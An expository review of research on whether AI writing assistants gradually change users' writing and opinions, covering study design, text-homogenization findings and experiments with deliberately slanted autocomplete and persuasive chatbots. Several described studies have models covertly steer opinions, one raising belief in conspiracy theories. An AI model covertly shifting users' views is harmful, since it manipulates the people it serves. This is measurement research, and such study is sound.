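# How to detect slow changes in people who use AI assistants: panel, diary and randomized long-term studies

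## What slow drift is and why one session cannot show it

Drift is a gradual change that repeated use of an AI assistant causes in a person's beliefs or writing. Someone who writes e-mails with an assistant every working day might, after some months, use shorter sentences or hold a slightly different view on a subject the assistant has often helped them write about. Homogenization is a related change in a group, in which people's texts or views become more alike, whether or not the average moves. Single-session experiments find effects on what people write and think, but evidence over months is scarce. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, list the lack of studies that track memory and reasoning over time among the field's open questions.

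### What the assistants do

A writing assistant is software that proposes text while a person writes. Most now use a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Autocomplete shows a continuation at the cursor when the writer pauses, and the writer can accept it with one keystroke. A drafting tool turns a short instruction into a whole message. An editing tool proposes changes to text the user has already written. A chat assistant answers questions in conversation, so it can affect a person's opinion before they start writing.

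One e-mail program can include most of these. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presents Help Me Write, which drafts or polishes a message, and Suggested Replies, which offers answers that fit the thread. Google's help page *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* also lists a side panel that summarizes the user's messages and generates content from them. Besides spelling and grammar, the Proofread tool suggests changes to conciseness, active voice, sentence structure and word choice, according to Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026).

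Uptake of AI writing suggestions seems high, though the figures are coarse. Fortune (2026) reported internal company data in which 70 percent of enterprise users of Help Me Write took the suggestion, but this figure does not show how often each user did so or how much they rewrote afterwards. According to a summary from Harvard, writing makes up 40 percent of work-related ChatGPT messages, and about two-thirds of those ask the model to edit, critique or summarize existing text rather than draft something new.

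### How repeated use could change a person

The simplest way drift can happen is through wording. A user who accepts the same kinds of edits for half a year may begin to write first drafts that no longer need them. Many people would call that learning, and drift need not be harmful. But if the same tool gives millions of people the same advice, their drafts could become more alike even as each one improves. Personalization may counter this. According to Fortune, for example, Gmail's suggested replies draw on the user's own past e-mails, greetings and sign-offs.

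Opinions could also shift in a less obvious way, when writers supply their own support for an assistant's suggestions. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an autocomplete assistant that favoured one side, and analysed logs from 1,291 earlier writing sessions, some of them without AI. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished forming a thought. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. The bar for agreement was low, and some accepted any sentence that did not contradict them. Many then added reasons or examples from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues connect this to self-persuasion, the finding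 that people are moved more by arguments they elaborate themselves than by arguments from outside.

An assistant can also narrow the ideas a writer considers, because writers can reject suggestions but don't choose which ones appear. One participant had planned to dwell on the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the words that writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Part of this association may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, and Bhat and colleagues do not present the result as strictly causal.

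Influence can also provoke resistance. Three of the 19 found the assistant mainly intrusive, and some writers answered its suggestions with counter-arguments, so long use might push a few people away from an assistant's position. Most felt in full control throughout, so users' own reports are a poor measure of influence. All of this happened within minutes, so these data can't be used to test the reasonable hypothesis that it adds up over months.

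### Changed text, changed people and what remains

"AI changes how people write" can mean several things. The weakest is that assisted text differs from unassisted text, which can be true even if the writer hasn't changed. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers collected 2.9 million ratings of about 10,000 paragraphs to measure how assistance alters what readers infer about writers and their views. Calling this a distortion assumes that the opinion in the text differs from the writer's own. If a company found that its staff's memos leaned one way after it introduced an assistant, it would not yet know whether the staff themselves had changed.

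A person can also change during use. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with a chat assistant. Before each new prompt, they rated their confidence in doing the task alone and their trust in the model. Confidence tended to fall from turn to turn, and trust tended to rise. The study took no measurements after the session, which allowed up to 30 minutes for writing, so confidence may have returned to its earlier level by the next morning.

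Carryover is an effect of past assistant use that shows when the person works without the assistant. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separated effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects "of" it, which appear when the person works without it. Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* describes the latter as durable "cognitive residues". Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on mindful engagement in the partnership. If the same holds for opinions, a user who accepts sentences without reading them would show less carryover than one who stops to justify them, which also fits the self-persuasion account. The number of suggestions a user accepts would then be a poor measure of how much that user has changed.

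In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had independent judges rate the opinions in participants' posts, and separately surveyed the participants' own attitudes after they wrote. Both measures moved towards the assistant's side. The survey supports the claim that participants' own attitudes shifted, which the ratings of the posts could not support alone. But participants answered it straight after the writing task, so it provides little evidence about their attitudes over the following week.

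### A moved average and a reduced spread

Drift and homogenization can occur together or separately, and a study that reports only averages can miss homogenization. For example, three people might rate a policy at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, then at 40, 50 and 60 after months with the same assistant. The mean is still 50 because the two changes cancel, but the sample standard deviation, a measure of spread, has fallen from 30 to 10. If all three ratings had instead risen by 10 points, the mean would have risen to 60 and the standard deviation would have stayed at 30.

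Looking for homogenization person by person can mislead. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) illustrates the problem with artificial test data in which nothing real changes. The mean is 10 both times, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.50. People who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second time, and high scorers fall in the same way, because extreme scores are partly due to luck that does not repeat. Anyone who followed only the extreme scorers would conclude that the group was converging, although its spread is the same both times. Campbell and Stanley therefore advise checking the spread of the whole population directly.

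### How small a slow change can be

An imaginary assistant for e-mails and memos makes suggestions that lean slightly to one side of a policy question, such as whether a city should charge cars to enter its centre. Office workers use it every working day. Their attitudes to the policy, measured from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully for), have a standard deviation of 25 points across people. After 26 weeks, the assistant has shifted its users' attitudes by an average of 2.5 points in the direction its suggestions lean. All these numbers are illustrative assumptions.

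Dividing the change by the standard deviation of the outcome gives a standardized effect of 2.5 / 25 = 0.1 SD, which researchers can compare with results from different scales. The size of the effect depends on which standard deviation they use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day Google DeepMind experiment with 992 people, divides by the variation left over after its model has accounted for stable differences between participants. This is normally smaller than the full spread between people, so the same change in points yields a larger standardized effect.

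A shift of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) is undetectable in any one person, whose answers vary by more than that from day to day, but it can matter in a large group. If attitudes follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and an SD of 25, moving everyone up by 2.5 points raises the share above 50 from 50 to about 54 percent. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern about many people using one biased model. The mean would also rise by 2.5 points if the assistant drew each person a tenth of the way towards a position of 75, but the SD would then fall to 22.5. That would be both drift and homogenization, and researchers could not distinguish it from a uniform shift by comparing averages alone.

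A shift of 2.5 points spread evenly over 130 working days is about 0.02 points a day, which no feasible single-session experiment could detect. A single session might well show a larger effect, perhaps 3 points on a survey straight after writing, but that result is consistent with several long-term outcomes. The effect may vanish overnight and return each day without accumulating, it may build up, or it may shrink as users learn to recognize the slant.

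The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows how a first session can mislead. Participants talked with a chatbot about relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day. After the first day, people with a personalized chatbot reported being less ready to take its advice than people with an ordinary one. Over later sessions, readiness rose in every group, fastest among those whose chatbot drew on an intake survey, and by the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably. Perceived closeness and competence also rose from session to session in all groups.

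### The causal question

Every participant in that experiment talked to an AI, so five days of measurements still can't show how closeness would have changed without one. The rise may come from the chatbot, or partly from people getting used to being in a study and answering its questionnaires.

To ask whether an assistant has caused drift is to compare two paths for the same person: the attitudes or writing of this person over time with the assistant, and those of the same person over the same period without it. In the notation of Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect on person u is

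Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y_t(u) is the outcome under the treatment (here, 26 weeks with the assistant) and Y_c(u) the outcome under the comparison condition (the same 26 weeks without it). The comparison is not between after and before. Suppose a user starts at 50, and bad news about traffic charges would have brought this person down to 46 in any case. With the assistant, the user ends at 48.5. The score has fallen by 1.5 points, and the assistant's effect is still +2.5.

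Nobody can observe the same person over the same period both with and without the assistant, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a light switch, one can get round this by looking with it off, then turning it on and looking again. This works if the result of "off" does not depend on when one tries it, and if having tried "off" does not alter the result of "on". Neither assumption is certain to hold for opinions over half a year, because news arrives and people remember the survey. Reversing the order is worse, because a researcher who takes the assistant away after 26 weeks and treats the next weeks as the condition without it has assumed that its effects do not carry over, which is what the study needs to test.

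Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average of Y_t(u) − Y_c(u) over many people rather than the difference for a single person, using some people to learn about one path and others to learn about the other. The average is the wrong summary for homogenization, as the scores of 20, 50 and 80 showed. Measuring homogenization requires comparing the spread of views in a population with the assistant to the spread in the same population without it.

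### Rival explanations

When a study uses other people to estimate how someone would have changed without the assistant, other causes can look like drift. One is a background trend, a change over time that would have happened without the assistant. Campbell and Stanley describe a 1940 classroom study in which students read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, and the students' attitudes shifted, more plausibly because of the war than the reading. They add that such events become a more plausible explanation as the gap between measurements grows. This is a problem for drift studies because elections, price rises and scandals can occur during the same 26 weeks that allow a small effect to build up. Assistants can also create a background trend. Sourati and colleagues point to effects on people who merely read AI-generated text, so colleagues who never use the assistant may change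 too, and comparing users with them would understate the assistant's total effect.

People who choose to use an assistant may also differ from non-users from the start. Keen users of the imaginary e-mail tool might be younger, write more, or already favour the traffic charge. Subtracting each group's starting score removes a fixed difference between the groups, but not a difference in how their views were already changing. If people who take up new software were already warming to the charge, support would rise more among users than non-users even if the assistant were neutral.

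Finally, the measure itself can change while the people stay the same. Essay graders grow stricter or more tired, so Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling early and late essays together so that graders do not know which came first. Language models that score text can change too. Bhat and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the topics in their essays, which is safe within one analysis. But if a study scored each month's memos as they came in, a new model version halfway through could produce a jump that looks like a change in the writers. Being measured also affects people. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 19.2 percent of participants said that the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Answering the same question about traffic charges every month for half a year may make someone think about the matter more than any assistant would.

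## What is known about assistants and people's writing

Most research on assistants and writing compares texts. A typical experiment gives one group of people an assistant and another group none, then checks whether the first group's pieces are more alike. They usually are, by a modest amount. These comparisons don't show whether the writers themselves have changed, and few studies have examined that.

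### How much more alike the texts become

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 19 studies that compared creative work by people using generative AI with creative work by people working alone. It pooled 61 effect sizes using a three-level model, which accounts for the tendency of results from the same study to resemble each other. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, meaning that assisted work was about a third of a standard deviation more alike than unassisted work. The estimate held up when the analysis was varied, and publication bias (the tendency of positive results to be published more often) did not explain it.

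If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.334 standard deviations means that the average assisted piece resembles its group more closely than about 63 percent of unassisted pieces resemble theirs. Readers would not notice this difference in a single text. The effect is measured in standard deviations of similarity scores, so it can't be compared with the 0.1 SD shift in attitudes in the example of the imaginary e-mail assistant.

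Convergence also depended on the task. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the researchers sorted the studies into idea generation, divergent thinking, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people solve a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, and the researchers found no strong evidence of differences among the other three categories. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people who consult the same model are more likely to receive the same ones. A memo about a traffic charge seems closer to the transport task than to the paperclip task.

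Some of the pooled studies compared real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. They found a small but significant fall in diversity, which suggests that convergence also happens outside the laboratory. These studies lacked random assignment, so other changes over the same years could have contributed to the fall.

A few studies gave participants a new creative task after they had stopped using the AI, and some of the similarity persisted. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. Like the real-world analysis, it rests on few studies. Few experiments of this kind last longer than one session, though one at Peking University ran for seven days.

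### Experiments on stories, essays and e-mails

People's writing can improve even as it becomes more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story with no AI, with the option of one short story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas were rated 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than those written without AI. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a book.

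The stories also moved closer to the average of the others in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. Stories by unaided writers spanned 8.1 points of that scale, so these shifts equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range. The percentages are hard to compare with effects in SD units because a range depends on the two most extreme stories. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, since each writer benefits from the help but the stories as a group become less varied.

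Autocomplete can make two groups' writing more alike while changing one group's writing more than the other's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44). Similarity within each country rose less (d = 0.26 among Indians and 0.33 among Americans). Suggestions moved Indians' texts towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' texts towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12).

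The e-mails are especially relevant to office assistants. A program that Agarwal and colleagues trained to guess the writer's country was right for 82.9 percent of unassisted e-mails but only 60 percent of assisted ones. There are no national dishes or festivals in a request for leave, so the program probably relied on subtler cues. These percentages are rough because there were 118 e-mails.

The test behind the rise in similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they come from 118 people and one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs. The estimate of 0.44 may still be right, but it is less certain than the tiny p-value suggests. Some convergence is also almost automatic, because one model supplied about 53 percent of the characters in assisted Indian texts and 42 percent in assisted American ones.

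When people can choose how much help to take from an assistant, users differ widely. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 US residents to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to a control group that wrote alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini in any way they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 took little or no text from it, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The other 27 used it heavily, and the share of their essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher than in the control group. This is a relative increase; for example, if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of every 100 essays by heavy users would be.

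The 68.9 percent describes the stance expressed in the essays rather than the writers' beliefs, because another language model read each essay and labelled it as for, against or neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavily assisted essays fail to convey their users' actual opinions. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

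Another difficulty is that random assignment decided who had access to the model but not who used it heavily. People without a firm view on money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this problem in a second analysis, of 86 essays about self-driving cars that students drafted and revised in 2021. Three language models revised the same first drafts using the same expert feedback, so every essay has both a human revision and machine revisions. The students' revisions were small and went in varied directions, while the models' revisions were larger and went in a shared direction, even when the instruction was to correct only grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks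 do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion that America is not ready for such cars.

AI assistance can make writers seem more extreme rather than more neutral. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions and then edited AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Readers who did not know which version they were seeing rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. This result may differ from that of the essays on happiness because the model in this study always received the writer's position before it wrote, as a rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph. Someone facing an open question can ask for an essay without taking a side.

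AI also made the writers seem more alike. Readers' judgements varied less on 22 of 29 attributes, and the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, which Campbell and Stanley described, but this can't explain the fall in the overall standard deviation.

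Writers edited the AI version in 23 percent of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said this was because it better reflected their opinion. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers that AI can make opinions seem more extreme did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred. People who repeatedly endorse a more confident version of their opinion could plausibly come to hold it more confidently, but comparing paragraphs cannot test this.

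### What editing and incentives change

Many experiments restrict what people can do with the AI and give them little reason to improve on its output. Jo and Raghavan (2026) addressed both limitations in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*. They gave 200 people about 20 minutes to write a story of 250 to 350 words. Half had a general-purpose assistant running GPT-5 mini and could ask it for anything. In each half, some people could earn a bonus for originality and the others for technical quality.

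Ninety-one percent of the people with AI asked for at least one complete draft, and the first drafts were very similar to each other. In the group with the originality bonus, their average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.22 for stories by people who wrote alone for the same bonus. It fell to 0.26 in the submitted stories, so editing and further prompting had removed about three quarters of the excess similarity on this measure. The submitted stories written with AI had almost no more word overlap than the unaided ones, but they were still more alike on most measures of meaning and style.

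The originality bonus made assisted stories more diverse but had no detectable effect on those written without AI. People with this bonus copied less from the assistant. Jo and Raghavan measured copying as the share of ten-word sequences in the final story that had first appeared in the assistant's output. Most participants copied either very little or a great deal. Stories by those who copied little were nearly as varied as stories by people without AI, while those by people who copied a great deal were much more alike. The comparison between low and high copying was not part of the registered plan, and participants chose for themselves how much to copy, just as participants in the experiment on money and happiness chose heavy use.

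These results suggest that d = 0.334 is not a fixed property of the technology, and that human editing protects variety mainly when people have a reason to edit. Few employers reward originality in memos, and the people who wrote the political paragraphs left 77 percent of the AI versions unchanged.

Jo and Raghavan's participants who copied most reported more experience with AI than those who copied little, averaging 2.52 versus 1.81 on a scale from 0 to 4. A single session can't show whether regular use makes people rely more on AI text, in which case convergence could grow over time, or whether people who like such text become regular users.

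### Large collections of text

Outside the laboratory, researchers have looked for convergence in what people publish. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts. To study change over time, they used 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. For each month from January 2018, they calculated how much the texts' scores for writing complexity varied. They tested whether the trend in this variance changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

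The variance fell in all three collections after the release. On Reddit it began to decline without a sudden drop. Among the abstracts it had already been falling, and it then fell faster. In the news articles it dropped abruptly and then declined further, but the further decline only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the news data ended a year after the release.

Sourati and colleagues also ran a Granger causality test, which tests prediction rather than causation. They checked whether adding the past share of AI-generated text improved a forecast of the variance made from its own past values. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for the news. The Reddit evidence is weak because the forecast looked back 20 months and the data ended only 24 months after ChatGPT's release.

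Even a perfect version of this analysis could not show that any person had changed, because the stories of 2019 and those of 2024 come largely from different authors. Suppose that everyone's unaided writing stays exactly as it was, but a share p of all texts now passes through an assistant. The variance of the whole collection is then

V = (1 − p)·V_h + p·V_a + p(1 − p)·D²,

where V_h is the variance among unassisted texts, V_a the variance among assisted texts and D the difference between the two averages. Let V_h be 1 and V_a be 0.5. If a fifth of the texts are assisted and the averages are equal, V is 0.9. The collection has lost a tenth of its variance although nobody writes any differently without the tool.

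The same formula shows that convergence can be missed. If assisted texts also score one point higher on average, V becomes 1.06, so the collection looks more varied even though the assisted texts are more alike. Topics and editorial rules can also change over time. So can the mix of authors, for example if AI encourages people who have never posted stories to start. Following the same authors through the period keeps that mix constant, but some of their texts may still be assisted.

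In another part of the study, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts from before ChatGPT. Where the reduction was significant, rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 percent, or the standard deviation by 11 to 29 percent. But the variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of research abstracts. The rewrites mostly kept their meaning, and 87 percent scored above 0.95 on a measure of similarity to the original. A high score does not guarantee that the argument survived, because reversing a clause, as happened in the student's essay on self-driving cars, changes only a few words. The original writers had finished before ChatGPT existed, so the experiment shows only what the models do to text.

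A comparison of news articles found no such loss of variety. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, measured lexical diversity, the variety of words within a text, in 33,020 articles from 2018 and 29,047 from 2024. Two of their three measures barely changed, differing about as much between the two years as between two halves of the same year's articles. The third rose from 214 to 255, which indicates more variety. But words typical of language models rose from 0.230 to 0.347 percent of the words counted.

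This is good evidence that the vocabulary of news articles had not become poorer by 2024, but weaker evidence against homogenization. If every journalist replaced repeated words with the same alternatives, each article's vocabulary would become more varied, but the articles would become more alike. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions similarly raised the lexical diversity of Indian texts to the level of American texts. Fitterer and colleagues also doubt that their measures can reveal homogenization across a large collection of texts.

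College applications seem to show both changes. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares personal statements from before and after ChatGPT at four US universities, with a total sample of 372,793. Lexical diversity rose, which the researchers interpret as surface variety that masks a convergence of ideas. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version with 83,160 applicants, describes the same pattern. Different people apply each year, so these essays also cannot show whether any applicant's writing changed.

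### Texts and the people who write them

Nearly all of these findings concern text that people wrote with an assistant or text that a model rewrote without them. The experiments on stories, essays and e-mails measured what people produced while help was available, and the large collections mix assisted and unassisted writing. The findings support the claim that assistance makes texts more alike, especially when people keep much of what the model suggests, but they do not establish drift or carryover.

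The heavy users' sense of a lost voice and the preference for AI paragraphs are findings about the writers, but in both cases people were judging a text they had just finished.

Speech is closer to people's own language, since they usually talk without an assistant. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are becoming more common in everyday conversation. This population-wide trend does not show whether individual speakers picked up the words from using AI themselves, from reading text others had made with it, or from people around them.

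The most direct evidence about people comes from a few studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis that gave participants another task after the AI session. Those tasks were creative, so the results do not settle whether months of accepting suggestions would change the e-mails someone writes alone.

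## What is known about assistants and people's opinions

Studies of opinion come closer than most studies of writing to showing a change in people, because participants usually write with the assistant and then answer a survey without it. An assistant slanted toward one view can shift those answers within minutes. Almost all the evidence on how long such shifts last comes from conversations with chatbots that researchers had told to persuade, rather than from writing with an assistant.

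### Slanted autocomplete and the survey that follows

In a one-session test, researchers set up an assistant to favour one side of a question. They randomly assign people to write about that question with the assistant or alone, and then everyone takes the same attitude survey. Because assignment is random, the groups should have held similar views beforehand, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the assistant.

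Jakesch and colleagues ran one of the first such tests with a large language model. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, a third received suggestions from GPT-3 in favour of social media, and a third received suggestions against it. Hidden instructions steered the model back to the assigned side even when the writer argued the opposite, and raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences it suggested supported that side.

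Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's position. In the survey, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Only 10 percent of participants who shared the assistant's view, and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it, found its suggestions unbalanced.

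People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, but only about 14 percent of these participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. A more serious limitation is that Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They instead asked participants after the task what they had believed before it, and the assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 0.14 standard deviations. A study that relies on people's memory of their earlier views could therefore miss part of the change.

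*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote without AI help, and some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. The researchers mixed unrelated questions into the survey to disguise its purpose.

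People with the slanted autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The imaginary e-mail assistant has a much milder slant and shifts attitudes by only 2.5 points in 26 weeks.

The static list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, so new information can't be the whole explanation. However, the two also differed in timing, since people read the list once before writing but saw the suggestions as they wrote. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of autocomplete users who accepted no suggested words. These users chose not to accept anything, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways, but the result makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to accepted text.

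Unlike the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the second experiment measured participants' opinions in advance. It surveyed 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 this time, and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who saw them moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not move.

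### Why warnings did not help

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions, and the researchers do not know why.

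Warnings do work in some other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples, first with recommendations from a biased AI and then alone. A warning about AI errors reduced the bias they carried into the unassisted trials.

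A plausible explanation is that people in those experiments could see which judgement came from the AI and discount it, whereas an autocomplete phrase becomes part of the writer's own sentence. A general warning does not tell the writer which phrases are biased, and each phrase may be true on its own. By the time of a debrief, the writer has also come up with personal reasons for the position, and learning that the tool was biased does not refute them. Correcting specific claims may work better than a general warning. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it, but a debrief that corrected the false claims could undo the increase.

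### How writing could move an opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible mechanisms. In cognitive dissonance, people adjust the attitude they report to fit what they have just written. In self-perception, they infer their attitude from their own text, as an observer would. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, so they are easier to recall during the survey. All three depend on the person's own writing, which would help explain why autocomplete had more effect than a list.

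Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether the assistant's arguments had persuaded writers. Some suggestions probably raised points that writers had not thought of. But such persuasion should build up as people read more arguments, and the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence.

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* showed that people stop to judge a suggestion and, if they keep it, often add their own support. Bhat and colleagues also used the logs to estimate how long this judging takes. Participants took about 31 percent of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, compared with 72 seconds in a simulation of the control group's natural pauses. Participants apparently spent much of the time they saved on typing judging suggestions instead.

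Judging suggestions could also explain why people who accept none still shift, because they have to read a suggestion to reject it. But some people may stop judging them. Two interviewees said that after about four sentences they trusted the assistant enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. If such trust grows over months, assisted texts would lean further towards the assistant's position. The writers' own opinions may not shift with them, since people have little chance to persuade themselves with suggestions they don't read.

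The effects of these mechanisms may also last for different lengths of time. Arguments that are just fresh in memory should lose their influence within hours or days, while reasons that a writer has connected to personal experience might have a lasting influence. Neither autocomplete experiment can distinguish these possibilities, because neither included a follow-up survey after the session.

### How long shifts from conversations last

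Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. On a nine-point scale, the average rating for scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later, when 47 people returned. Among 26 people, the average for scenarios where the chatbot argued for strictness rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later.

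Chance may account for part of this. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so regression to the mean alone would have moved ratings in the chatbot's direction. The neutral scenarios are an imperfect control because their average combines high and low ratings, whose chance movements cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that supplementary analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem.

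They also conclude that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the evidence for this is weak. After the first session, the average for leniency scenarios fell by another 0.17 points, the same amount as the average for neutral scenarios.

A much larger study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), found that the effect of a conversation did not fade over two months. Its 2,190 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, or discussed an unrelated topic with the control group, in three rounds that took 8.4 minutes on average. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent. In the first of the two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale. The researchers contacted these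 participants again after 10 days and two months and found no significant change since the conversation. The effect was still 12.7 points when they assumed that the 14 percent who did not answer had returned to their original beliefs.

These detailed figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. The notice, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20 percent that lasts two months.

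Other conversations have had less lasting effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect on British adults' political opinions remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect faded within a week. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up. When 2,782 people rated their attitudes again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

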